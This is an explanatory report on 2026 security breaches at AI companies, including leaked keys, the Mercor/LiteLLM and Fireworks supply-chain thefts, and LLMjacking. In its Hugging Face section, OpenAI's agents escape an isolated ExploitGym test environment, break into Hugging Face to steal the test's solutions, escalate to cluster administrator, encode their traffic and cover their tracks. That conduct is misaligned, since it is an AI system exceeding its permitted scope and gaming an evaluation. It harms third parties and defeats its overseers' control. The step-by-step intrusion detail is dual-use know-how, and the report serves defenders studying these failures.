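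Five days later, a security researcher noticed that Anthropic had published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic distributes the tool through npm, a public library of software packages, in a compressed form that is hard to read. Version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program back to the original code. TechSpot put the file at 59.8 megabytes, enough to reconstruct about 512,000 lines of code. People copied the code to several places on GitHub within hours, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), so Anthropic could no longer take it back.

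Anthropic confirmed the leak and said that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that it did not expose the model's weights either. Claude Code is the software that gives the model instructions and lets it use other programs. A competitor could study how Anthropic built it, and a security researcher told Nolan that the leak might also reveal nonpublic details of Anthropic's internal systems.

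The same researcher thought somebody had bypassed the usual release checks, but Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, the mistake passed through the normal process, which is arguably more worrying, especially as an early version of Claude Code had leaked its source in February 2025.

### Keys to private models in public code

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accidentally published a key to its models on GitHub. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked keys, found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. Some appeared to have been trained on data from Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla.

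GitGuardian alerted the employee on March 2, 2025. The key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian wrote to xAI's security team. xAI told GitGuardian to use the company's programme for reporting security flaws, and a few hours later the GitHub page disappeared. That July, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency published another xAI key, which gave access to more than four dozen models, KrebsOnSecurity reported.

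These keys let a stranger query the models but not download the weights. The models' answers can still reveal information about their training data, so a key to a model trained on a company's private records puts some of those records at risk. A thief would have to extract them piece by piece and might get only fragments or inaccurate versions.

Wiz's *Exposure Report* examined companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms, and found that 65 percent of those examined had leaked working secrets, such as access keys. One company, which Wiz did not name, had leaked a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models. The token would probably have let a thief copy weights directly, because companies generally store the model files themselves on Hugging Face, and permission to read a private model there normally includes permission to download its weights.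 Wiz also found several employees' keys to Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs, and said that these leaked the training data of many private models.

The token was in a deleted fork, a copy of a project that somebody had made on GitHub and then removed. Wiz searched deleted forks, old versions of files and employees' personal pages because ordinary scanners often miss them. One company had leaked a secret even though it had no public code of its own and only 14 members on GitHub. Almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or got no reply, so some of these keys may have kept working long after Wiz found them.

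### Publishing from the same place as private work

Most of these mistakes happened while people were publishing something, or in a system built for publishing. Microsoft's researchers were giving away models from an account that also held their colleagues' backups. Anthropic kept drafts in the same store as its published posts, and it built a public package from files that included the debugging file. The leaked keys were mostly in or near code that programmers had shared. DeepSeek's database may be an exception, since nothing suggests that the company was trying to publish anything from it.

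AI developers publish a lot of models, datasets and code, and the people who do it usually also work on private versions. Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak said in The Record's *Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data from employee workstations* that cases like Microsoft's are hard to avoid when many teams handle huge amounts of data, share it with colleagues and join open-source projects. Keeping everything in one place saves these teams from copying terabytes before each release.

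Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything that outsiders will download. If Microsoft's researchers had used one, the same link would have exposed only models that were already public. The link would still have let a stranger replace those models, so it also needed to be read-only. A lab that stores open and unreleased models in one account takes a bigger risk than Microsoft's researchers did, because a link with the same scope would let anyone download the unreleased weights.

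## Hugging Face, 2026: from a malicious dataset to cluster administrator

The Hugging Face token that Wiz found in a deleted fork gave access to one company's private models, but in July 2026 intruders got into the systems that run Hugging Face itself. People and companies use the site to publish and store AI models, datasets and small web applications called Spaces, some public and some private. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, counted 187 million files in the public datasets alone. Hugging Face rents servers from AWS, so it is also a cloud customer.

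The intruders were OpenAI's AI agents, language models that can run programs and choose their next step from the results. OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack with ExploitGym, a test in which models try to exploit real software flaws. The agents left a test environment that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the test's solutions and broke in to copy them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and the latter did most of the work.

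### Four and a half days of logs

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, gives a much fuller timeline. The company counted about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13, according to its summary, which is reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face retrieved the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and matched them to its own records. The count includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the real number is probably higher.

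noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the daily figures, which add up to 17,613:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Taking over servers and clusters |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
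| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out and covering tracks |

Most of these actions achieved nothing. Only 56 copied data out, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half of the four and a half days (Hatagale, 2026, *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*).

### A base on a Modal customer's account

The agents worked from a third-party machine hosted by Modal, a New York company that rents out computing power for AI work. One of Modal's customers had put an application online that ran any code a visitor submitted, without requiring a login. The application came from CyberGym, an older hacking test related to ExploitGym. By 04:01 UTC on July 9, the agents had full control of the environment it ran in.

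Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune that the customer's mistake "allowed anyone on the internet to use their sandboxes for code execution" and that Modal's own platform was not compromised (Nolan, 2026, *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*). Modal has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI, which had its agents' records, came to the same conclusion in its technical report on the incident. The isolation between Modal's customers seems to have held.

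Some early descriptions made this sound more like a stolen login. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the models had accessed a customer account at Modal. OpenAI (2026) had listed what appears to be the same account among several that its models opened with exposed credentials. OpenAI later reported that the application did not require a credential.

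The agents used the customer's machine to relay requests, run programs and pass results to one another. They kept stolen credentials and other files in a second outsider's account at a storage service that OpenAI did not name. They got into that account with a login that its owner had accidentally published.

### Workers that opened strangers' files

Hugging Face shows visitors a preview of a dataset's first rows. To produce it, programs called workers open the uploaded files on Hugging Face's production servers. These files regularly come from people the company knows nothing about.

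The agents uploaded their files with other members' credentials. On July 10, one agent found 14 of these credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face and confirmed that they allowed uploads. They were probably not hard to find, since Ayrey's scan found 221,303 working credentials of all kinds in 6,003 public datasets.

On July 11 an agent uploaded a dataset in HDF5, a common format for scientific data. An HDF5 file can point to another file for its contents. The agent's dataset pointed to a file on the worker's system, and the worker opened that file and returned its contents in the preview. Hugging Face's check on where datasets could point covered web addresses but not local files.

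The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* argued that this was not a flaw in HDF5. The feature is documented and as old as the format, and the software that reads HDF5 files has only the permissions of the program that uses it. That seems right, and it makes the service that accepts the files responsible. Hugging Face could have turned the feature off for uploads or kept secrets where the worker could not read them.

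The agents then found a worse flaw, called template injection, in which a program that fills in blanks in a piece of text treats part of the text as instructions, and an outsider can write that part. The agents put their instructions in a dataset's settings, which let them run their own programs on the worker. OpenAI counted 41 workers where they did this. Hugging Face's first disclosure described both flaws as ways to run code, but its later timeline showed that the HDF5 flaw only let the agents read data.

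### Secrets in the worker's settings

The leaked file contained the worker's environment variables, the values that a system passes to a program when it starts. Companies often use them to give programs passwords and keys, because it is easy and keeps the secrets out of the code. But anyone who can read the variables can read those secrets.

One of them was a non-expiring password to an internal database. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* reports that the agents logged in to the database six minutes after taking control of a server. The database held operational records for the preview service, including search logs. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents changed anything in it or copied it in bulk.

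One agent also posted a production credential where agents in separate test runs could read it. Another used it to obtain cloud storage keys, confirmed that they worked and identified the bucket they opened. OpenAI's report does not describe the bucket's contents. Hugging Face found that the agents opened only five customer datasets in the whole intrusion, so they evidently did not use the keys to copy its users' models.

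The preview program needs a database password to work, but Hugging Face could have split the job between one program that opens strangers' files and has no secrets, and another that has the password and never opens the files.

### The metadata service, seven years after Capital One

Paige Thompson probably obtained her credential by getting Capital One's firewall to relay a request to the metadata service. OpenAI's agents first tried something similar by uploading a dataset that directed the worker to the metadata service's address, but Hugging Face's software blocked the request because the address was not on its allowlist.

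Once the agents could run programs on the worker, they requested the credential from there and received it. Version 2 of AWS's metadata service does not prevent this, although its default limit of one network hop might have helped. Hugging Face's workers ran in containers, which usually add a hop, so the company had presumably raised the limit, still accepted version 1 requests, or let the workers share the server's network. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked the workers from reaching the metadata service only after the intrusion.

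The credential gave much less access than the one Thompson took, which opened the bank's storage directly. Hugging Face's server role could authenticate the server to its cluster, but when an agent running on GPT-5.6 tried to use it to list the rest of the cluster or read its secrets, the cluster denied the requests. Companies that follow current advice on narrow roles should get the same protection. Here it only delayed the agents, which got around it through the cluster's own permissions. AWS's newer defaults do not cover those permissions.

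### From one server to administrator

Hugging Face manages its servers with Kubernetes, widely used software that runs many servers as one cluster. Kubernetes runs each program in a pod, a compartment that separates it from the other programs on the same server. Each program has an identity called a service account. Hugging Face wrote the Kubernetes rules for what each service account may do in its clusters, which are separate from the cloud provider's permissions.

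A server in a Kubernetes cluster can request service account tokens for the pods it hosts, because it has to supply the pods with them. The agents posed as the server and obtained a token for a storage driver, a program that attaches disks to pods. Hatagale reports that the driver's account could create pods anywhere in the cluster, although its job does not require that.

Hugging Face also had no rule to reject pods that asked for access to the whole server. At 19:53 UTC on July 11, the agents created such a pod, which gave them full control of the server it ran on. They spread to eleven servers and set their programs to restart if deleted.

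From there they could read more of the cluster's stored credentials. Kubernetes keeps these in objects called secrets, and one of Hugging Face's secrets had 136 entries, according to Hatagale and to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026). Both call the entries keys, the Kubernetes term for entry names, so they were not necessarily encryption keys. Permission to read a secret covers all its entries, so a program that needed one of the 136 could also read the other 135.

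One entry was for a tool that Hugging Face uses to manage access to its clusters. The tool should have had a separate, limited credential for each cluster, but the company had mistakenly created one credential for several clusters and put its account in a built-in administrators' group. At 22:43 UTC the agents used that credential and became administrators of two clusters within one second.

OpenAI dates this step closer to midnight and describes the result more cautiously, as administrator-level access to one cluster and control of a server in another. But it agrees about the speed. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

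trackr.live argues that after the first break-in nearly every step used a valid credential or a permission that Hugging Face had already granted. The flaws in the dataset software got the agents onto one worker. Hugging Face could have fixed those flaws and still have been one new bug away from the same result.

### How cluster permissions lead to stored data

Storage buckets have their own permissions, so a Kubernetes administrator can't automatically open them. But the programs in the cluster can open at least the files they use there. An administrator can read the credentials stored for any of these programs, start a new program under any service account, and look inside a program while it runs.

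Suppose a company runs ten programs in one cluster and gives each a role that can read only one bucket. A thief who takes over one program can read only that program's bucket, unless the thief becomes the cluster's administrator and can use all ten roles. The cluster's rules therefore matter as much as the storage rules. Customer-managed keys and temporary credentials do little to stop an administrator, who can act as any program allowed to use them.

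One of the credentials the agents took from the cluster was the key with which Hugging Face signs the tokens that identify its users and services, so they could produce valid tokens themselves. On July 12 an agent on the Modal customer's machine used a token made this way to download a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account. Because the token was new, revoking the stolen tokens would not have prevented the download, and neither would anything the user could have done to protect the account. Hugging Face had to replace the signing key.

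Hugging Face's private code repositories accepted connections only from the company's own network, a restriction that worked like a network allow list. The agents got past this too. One of the 136 entries was a key to the company's virtual private network (VPN), which connects approved machines to that network over the internet. The agents added the Modal customer's machine to the VPN and could then reach the repositories from it. Tailscale, which supplies the VPN, wrote that short-lived identities and safer defaults could have reduced the risk.

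### What the agents took and what they left alone

Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The agents also took four private code repositories and credentials for the company's VPN, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging service. Judging by what they opened and took, they were looking only for the test solutions and whatever would help them find those.

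Some of the private data passed through public datasets. The agents encrypted a 16-megabyte CyberGym archive, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset. Another agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, and OpenAI does not mention encryption in that case. Anyone could in principle have copied those rows while they were public.

The company found no changes to its users' public models, datasets or Spaces, and the software packages it publishes matched their expected fingerprints. But the agents had come fairly close to changing its software. They could write to its source code, and on July 13 they made a change in a private repository, proposed merging it and triggered the automatic tests, which ran a small program of theirs. Hugging Face's developers never merged the change, and somebody deleted it.

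These findings come mostly from Hugging Face, and in August noze pointed out that no outside investigator had confirmed them. OpenAI's report, which uses the agents' own records, supports much of what Hugging Face found and describes no theft of models. Hugging Face still advised all its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

### Where permissions held

Hugging Face had set up its cloud account more carefully than its clusters. The agents tested what they could do in the account with dry runs, which check whether an action would be allowed without performing it. Hatagale reports that when they tried to make real changes, the cloud's permission system blocked every one. The agents had become administrators of the clusters but not of the AWS account, so they could not, for instance, delete its storage.

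The database account let the agents read but not write. The server's role could not read the cluster's secrets, which the agents reached only through the storage driver's account. An ordinary limit on that account, or a rule against pods that control their servers, would probably have forced them to look for another way. They made thousands of attempts and might have found one, but the search would have taken longer and left more signs for Hugging Face to notice.

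### Why the alert did not bring anyone

Hugging Face detected the intrusion. It uses language models to sort its security alerts, and this system connected several suspicious events. But the system did not raise the alert to a high enough severity to page anyone on call, according to Hatagale.

On Saturday, July 11, the agents averaged more than five actions a minute, and late that evening they became administrators. The last action that Hugging Face recorded was almost 40 hours later, on Monday afternoon, after its security team had cut the agents' network access. Most of the theft took place in those hours, including the download of the 731-megabyte file and the copying of source code. If a responder had come in on Saturday evening, when the agents first took control of a server, the agents might never have got the administrator credential.

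The agents' communications were also hard to recognise because many of their instructions and results passed through reputable public services. One was Hugging Face itself, where captured workers checked a public dataset for new instructions every five seconds. The agents also encoded much of the text, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. Hugging Face recovered the rest after working out the encoding.

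The investigation was delayed because Hugging Face first gave the logs to commercial AI models, whose safety rules blocked much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and reported that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It ran the model on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company.

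Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Despite the delay, it discovered the intrusion itself within days, unlike Capital One.

OpenAI made the connection only after its own systems raised an alert on July 19. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the outside storage account. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in.

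## Mercor and Fireworks, 2026: theft from companies that hold others' AI data

The agents that broke into Hugging Face opened its users' private datasets, and the users could have done little to prevent it. AI developers take the same risk whenever a supplier holds their data. In 2026 thieves broke into two such suppliers, Mercor and Fireworks AI. Mercor is a startup that recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 businesses.

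### The poisoned releases of LiteLLM

The theft from Mercor began with LiteLLM, a free code library that gives programs a single way to use more than 100 language models. It gets nearly 95 million downloads a month, according to TechInformed. A program that uses LiteLLM needs a key for each model provider it calls. Companies often keep these keys in environment variables on the machine that runs the program, as Hugging Face did with its database password.

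A hacking group called TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free program that checks software for known flaws. The group had planted malicious code in Trivy, which LiteLLM's developers ran automatically while preparing releases. The developers said in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) that they believed the break-in had started with Trivy. The group stole the credentials of someone who publishes LiteLLM, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

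At 10:39 UTC on March 24, 2026, the group uploaded its own release of LiteLLM, version 1.82.7, to PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install shared code. Version 1.82.8 followed soon afterwards. Both bypassed LiteLLM's usual release process. The source code on GitHub never changed, so a user who read it before installing would have found nothing wrong.

The malicious code searched each machine for environment variables, cloud keys, database passwords, Kubernetes cluster tokens, and the keys engineers use to log in to servers. It encrypted whatever it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. NHS Digital, which issues security alerts to England's health service, warned that the code also installed a component that survived a restart.

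Accounts differ on how long people could install these releases. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital puts the block at 13:38, three hours after the first upload. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) said in *Security Townhall Updates* that PyPI had deleted them by 16:00. At LiteLLM's average of about 2,200 downloads a minute, 40 minutes would be 88,000 downloads and three hours almost 400,000.

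Many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions, because careful companies "pin" their software, meaning they keep installing one chosen version until somebody decides to change it. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run package was safe for the same reason. But other AI tools include LiteLLM as a component and install it automatically, so a company could have received a poisoned release without knowing it used the library.

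### From LiteLLM to Mercor

On March 31, Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. It was the first company to do so publicly, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), the SANS Internet Storm Center's running account of the attacks.

Mercor has not explained what happened between the installation of the library and the theft. Hartman repeated a report that the thieves first got in with a stolen credential for Tailscale, the same VPN service through which OpenAI's agents later reached Hugging Face's private code. Most likely, a Mercor machine installed a poisoned release, the malware stole the VPN credential, and the thieves used it to join the company's private network. But Mercor has not confirmed the Tailscale report, and the credential could have leaked in some other way.

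Wiz's investigators found that, in attacks on other companies, TeamPCP used an ordinary secret-scanning tool to check which stolen keys still worked. Within 24 hours of that check, it began listing the roles, servers, databases, buckets and clusters in the victim's cloud account. Anyone who installed a poisoned release therefore had perhaps a day or two to replace their keys.

Then a different group, Lapsus$, announced that it had Mercor's data. Lapsus$ is an extortion gang that usually breaks into companies by tricking people into giving up their logins. Wiz's researchers thought TeamPCP had recently started working with Lapsus$, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). It wasn't clear how Lapsus$ had got the data.

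### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

Mercor confirmed only that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, that its security team had contained the incident, and that outside investigators were working on it. Mercor's spokesperson did not answer when Fortune and The Record asked about Lapsus$'s claims.

Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen as much as four terabytes. Hartman lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte database of users, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents, including passports. The samples the gang published appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of Mercor's AI system talking to contractors. They suggest that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's internal data, but they don't show how much. An extortion gang has reason to exaggerate, and The Record had earlier reported a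 claim of only hundreds of gigabytes.

Some coverage presented the hackers' claim as an established finding. The Next Web wrote that Mercor had found about four terabytes exposed, but took the breakdown from court filings and the hackers. Such filings can include a hacker's claim without additional evidence. On April 1, Hawaii resident Lisa Gill sued Mercor in federal court in California, alleging that poor security had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. The exposed information may include contractors' names and Social Security numbers.

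If Lapsus$'s breakdown is right, about three-quarters of what it took was video and identity documents belonging to people who had worked for Mercor or applied to, and those people can't replace their faces and voices the way a company can replace a key.

### Meta's pause and the labs' investigations

The AI labs were more worried about information that would take up very little of those four terabytes. To order training data from a supplier, a lab has to explain what it wants, such as which tasks experts should attempt and how to grade the answers. A competitor could learn a good deal about how the lab trains its models from a few documents of these instructions. Mercor was working for several competing labs at once.

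Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated. OpenAI continued its projects but was checking whether the thieves had obtained any of its proprietary training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, which drew on Wired's reporting. OpenAI said the breach did not affect its users' data, Benzinga reported. That is easy to believe, because a company that hires experts to write training examples has little need for ChatGPT users' conversations. Anthropic had not commented publicly when The Next Web published its account on April 4.

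Neither Mercor nor any of the labs has said publicly that the thieves took a lab's training data or the instructions behind it. Meta's pause is weak evidence that they did, since a company might stop sending work to a supplier just because it couldn't yet tell whether the supplier's systems were safe.

### Other victims and a second poisoned release

For months, Mercor was one of the few known victims of the LiteLLM attack. By early April, Lapsus$ had released data it attributed to the drug company AstraZeneca, which had neither confirmed nor denied a breach. The data company Databricks was investigating a possible breach.

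In August the security companies CloudSEK and Hudson Rock said the attack had harvested credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* lists Cisco, Samsung, Salesforce, the London Stock Exchange Group, the defence company Thales and AWS among them. The thieves may not have used all of these credentials, so the figure does not show how many organisations lost data as Mercor did. CloudSEK also counted 434,000 compromised pipelines, the automated systems that build and test software. That number is hard to reconcile with a 40-minute window, unless the poisoned copy of Trivy accounts for many of the pipelines.

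Some of the stolen credentials still worked almost five months after the attack. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, tested some keys that the affected organisation insisted it had replaced and found them valid. The organisation had presumably missed some keys, which is easy to do without a complete list of what was on a machine.

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March. It isolated the steps from one another, added checks, and began signing its ready-to-run packages so that users could verify where they came from. On October 21, 2026, attackers got past these protections. LiteLLM (2026) wrote that "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stole credentials and let outsiders run programs on the machines that installed it. Users who checked the signature would have found it genuine, because a signature proves only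 which pipeline produced a release, not what is in it. The ready-to-run package, which had been safe in March, carried the malware this time. Users who had pinned an older version were safe both times.

### Fireworks' stolen credentials

Fireworks sells access to AI models with published weights, so businesses can use them without renting and managing their own servers. Customers can also upload datasets for Fireworks to fine-tune models on. To do this work, the company holds some of its customers' data and keys.

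On October 6, 2026, Fireworks found that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had used them to read environment variables in customers' evaluation jobs, which measure how well a model performs. Customers had stored keys and tokens for other services in those variables. Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or live requests to models (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*).

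On November 9, after an investigation with Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks reported that the intruder had also obtained customers' account and billing information and, for a limited number of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). Fireworks does not store card numbers. It blamed a financially motivated criminal group but has not explained how the group got Fireworks' internal credentials.

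The first bulletin wasn't necessarily careless. Three days into an investigation, a company may have no evidence of a theft because it hasn't looked everywhere yet. But customers who relied on the bulletin might have thought for a month that their datasets were safe.

### Development machines in another company's cloud

The second incident began on October 23 with an attack on a cloud provider, which Fireworks has not named, that hosted machines for its research and development. The next day an intruder used the provider to reach those machines and ran a program on them that exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that tens of thousands of files were involved, some containing customer data.

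Capital One and Snowflake's customers lost data through their own settings and accounts. In the Fireworks breach, the weakness was apparently on the provider's side, and Fireworks may have had no setting that would have fixed it. But Fireworks did decide how much customer data its development machines could reach. Engineers often want real data to test with, and development machines tend to have looser rules than the ones that serve customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists invoices, payment histories, datasets and other AI-related data among what was stolen.

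Fireworks noticed the second intrusion on the day it happened and saw no successful break-ins to its customer-facing systems after October 25. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the November bulletin, the company replaced credentials, withdrew unneeded account permissions, and tightened the network paths between its systems. For some services, it also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves, and it moved some training jobs to an isolated environment.

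### Whether the thieves got customers' weights

The thieves got some model weights. Fireworks said that a limited number of customers were affected and described the weights as incomplete, but did not explain what it meant. "Incomplete" could mean that the weights were checkpoints from unfinished training, as 杨 reads it, or that the thieves copied only part of a finished model.

A checkpoint from late in training may work nearly as well as the final model, while half of a model's files are close to useless on their own. Fireworks specialises in models with published weights, so the thieves could usually have downloaded the customer's starting model already and would gain only what the customer's own training had added. For a law firm or a software company, that could still be valuable, and it might reveal something about the private data used in training.

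Accounts of the bulletin also leave some doubt about which incident exposed the weights. Claims Journal connects the weights to the early October break-in, while 杨 lists everything stolen in both incidents together. Fireworks found no evidence that anyone had taken customers' requests to models or the models' answers. By default it stores neither for its main services, so a thief would have found little to copy.

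### Uber, Cursor and Notion

Three Fireworks customers have described what they lost. Each traces its incident to Fireworks, but David points out that none of the public statements confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

Uber had set up a cloud environment for its supplier and issued credentials for it. On October 7, the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its own credentials, somebody used the credentials Uber had issued to read drivers' licence data. Uber's alerts did not go off. The supplier notified Uber on October 9, and Uber then cut the connections. The supplier may not have known on October 6 whose credentials were at risk, but warning every customer that day would have given Uber a chance to act before the data was read.

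An attacker stole training data from Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket that the two companies used to share files, and the attacker used the key to copy files from it. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the files were records of sessions with its coding agent, mostly from 2025, which Cursor had permission to use for training models. They came from fewer than 0.05 percent of the users who had not turned on Cursor's privacy mode.

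Cursor had limited that key fairly well, giving it read-only access to a bucket set aside for sharing. But programmers sometimes show a coding agent their passwords and keys, and Cursor had failed to remove a few of these from the records. The attacker used them to get into online services that Cursor's staff relied on, and found old source code, customer support conversations, and more credentials that users had sent to the support team.

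The attacker then used one of the stolen credentials to replace copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the store where Cursor users install add-ons. The malicious copies were available for about 11 hours on October 29, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. Anthropic's own systems were not involved. The attacker had started with a read-only key to archived files and, in four or five steps, gained the ability to send malware to programmers.

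Cursor has since replaced its credentials, expanded the rules that limit where a credential works, and begun searching its other internal data for secrets.

Notion, whose software companies use for notes and documents, had given Fireworks transcripts of customers' chats with its AI assistant. Fireworks was sorting them so that customers could see how their staff used AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the dates on which it learned of the theft:

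| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2 | Fireworks says that attackers have accessed a small set of data, which turns out to be artificial test data |
| November 3 | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks |
| November 4 | Notion deletes its data at Fireworks |
| November 6 | Fireworks says that attackers may have accessed customer data |
| November 8 | Fireworks confirms which data |
| November 9 | Notion contacts the affected customers |

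The theft affected fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces, and most of the transcripts did not identify the writer or the company. Notion acted quickly, but deleting the data on November 4 could not retrieve copies the thieves already had. Notion advised affected customers to replace any password or key that anyone had pasted into a chat.

### Twelve attacks on AI platforms

Fireworks was one of many targets that month. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) of Wiz listed nine companies that had disclosed break-ins during October, and later added three more. Most of them run other companies' AI programs or sell tools for building them. Six of the original nine had given some indication of how the attackers got in:

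| Company | Date | Reported way in |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | October 6 | Stolen credentials |
| Zeabur | October 14 | Stolen credentials |
| Lightning AI | October 15 | Stolen credentials |
| OpenCode | October 16–17 | An old internal system |
| Railway | October 20 | A flaw in its build servers |
| Warp | October 23 | An outside supplier |

These attacks have no flaw or supplier in common, so several groups may have carried them out. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all saw signs of a swarm of AI agents. In every case with public details, the attackers looked for environment variables, especially those with keys to AI models. Zeabur is closing down because of its break-in.

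The best-documented case is Railway, which hosts other companies' applications. The attackers exploited an unknown flaw in the servers that build customers' programs and found a credential there. They tried it on several systems without success before it worked on one that Railway uses to manage internal tasks. That system held a copy of Railway's source code, and the attackers found a mistake in the code that let them obtain temporary cloud credentials.

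Those credentials led them to an encrypted database of customers' environment variables and the information needed to decrypt it. Railway estimated that the attackers could have decrypted the variables of up to 100,000 customer workspaces, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. Railway has not confirmed 100,000 victims.

Railway's engineers took almost 26 hours to get the attackers out. The attackers tried many routes at once, and the engineers worked in shifts to secure those routes in parallel. Both sides used AI agents. Whoever ended up with the keys ran up about $740,000 in AI charges, which Railway has promised to cover where the model providers won't refund them.

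### What happened to the stolen keys

Read and McCarthy tracked two companies' keys after a break-in at one of these platforms. Both keys gave access to Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, and both had previously been used heavily from the platform's own servers.

The first test came within 30 minutes of the theft. Somebody at a home internet address tried keys belonging to several organisations in about a minute, making a single request with each. They asked for Claude Fable 5.1, which neither key could use, and then for Opus 5.5, which worked. For the next few days the keys received between 14 and 120 requests a day, always about a minute apart. Read and McCarthy thought this was one automated job checking that both keys still worked.

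Four days after the first test, the thieves tried one key on models from a range of companies and looked up how much the account was allowed to use. They then made about 800,000 requests over thirty hours, more than seven a second, and about 90 percent succeeded. Three-quarters of the successful requests went to Anthropic's Opus models. The customer's rules let the key spread its requests across Amazon's data centres around the world, so the service slowed or refused only about 6 percent of requests for exceeding limits. The thieves stopped when somebody disabled the key.

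Restricting the key to the platform's IP addresses would have blocked the first request. Even without that restriction, the owner had four days to notice that a key normally used by a program in a data centre was also being used from a home internet connection. An alert for unfamiliar addresses might have caught this, but a spending alert would have missed it because usage was tiny.

Security companies call this kind of theft LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on November 2 with Mandiant, described markets for stolen access to language models. Mandiant had investigated several such thefts during the year, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Greig quotes its findings that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day at some companies and reached $1 million at others before they cut off access.

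Google found that the groups involved have begun to divide the work. Some break in and pass the stolen credentials to others, who resell cheap access to expensive models while the owner of the key gets the bill. This resembles the trade in infostealer logs that supplied the Snowflake thieves, except that the access loses its value as soon as somebody revokes the key. That may be why the thieves Wiz observed kept checking whether their keys still worked.

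Some of the buyers may want the answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. OpenCode and CommandCode, another of the hacked companies, blamed their break-ins on attempts at distillation, and Railway suspected the same. The evidence is mostly circumstantial. A burst of several hundred thousand requests could come from someone collecting training examples or from a reseller with many customers.

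### Thieves who want to use models and thieves who want weights

The October thieves mostly sought access to models, which suits people who want money quickly. A working key is a few dozen characters long, and a thief can start making money from it within an hour. Weights take up far more space, and a thief needs rented chips to run them and a buyer who can run them too. Most of these platforms also had no secret weights from a leading lab. Fireworks had customers' versions of published models, and the thieves took some weights there, though nothing suggests the weights were their main target.

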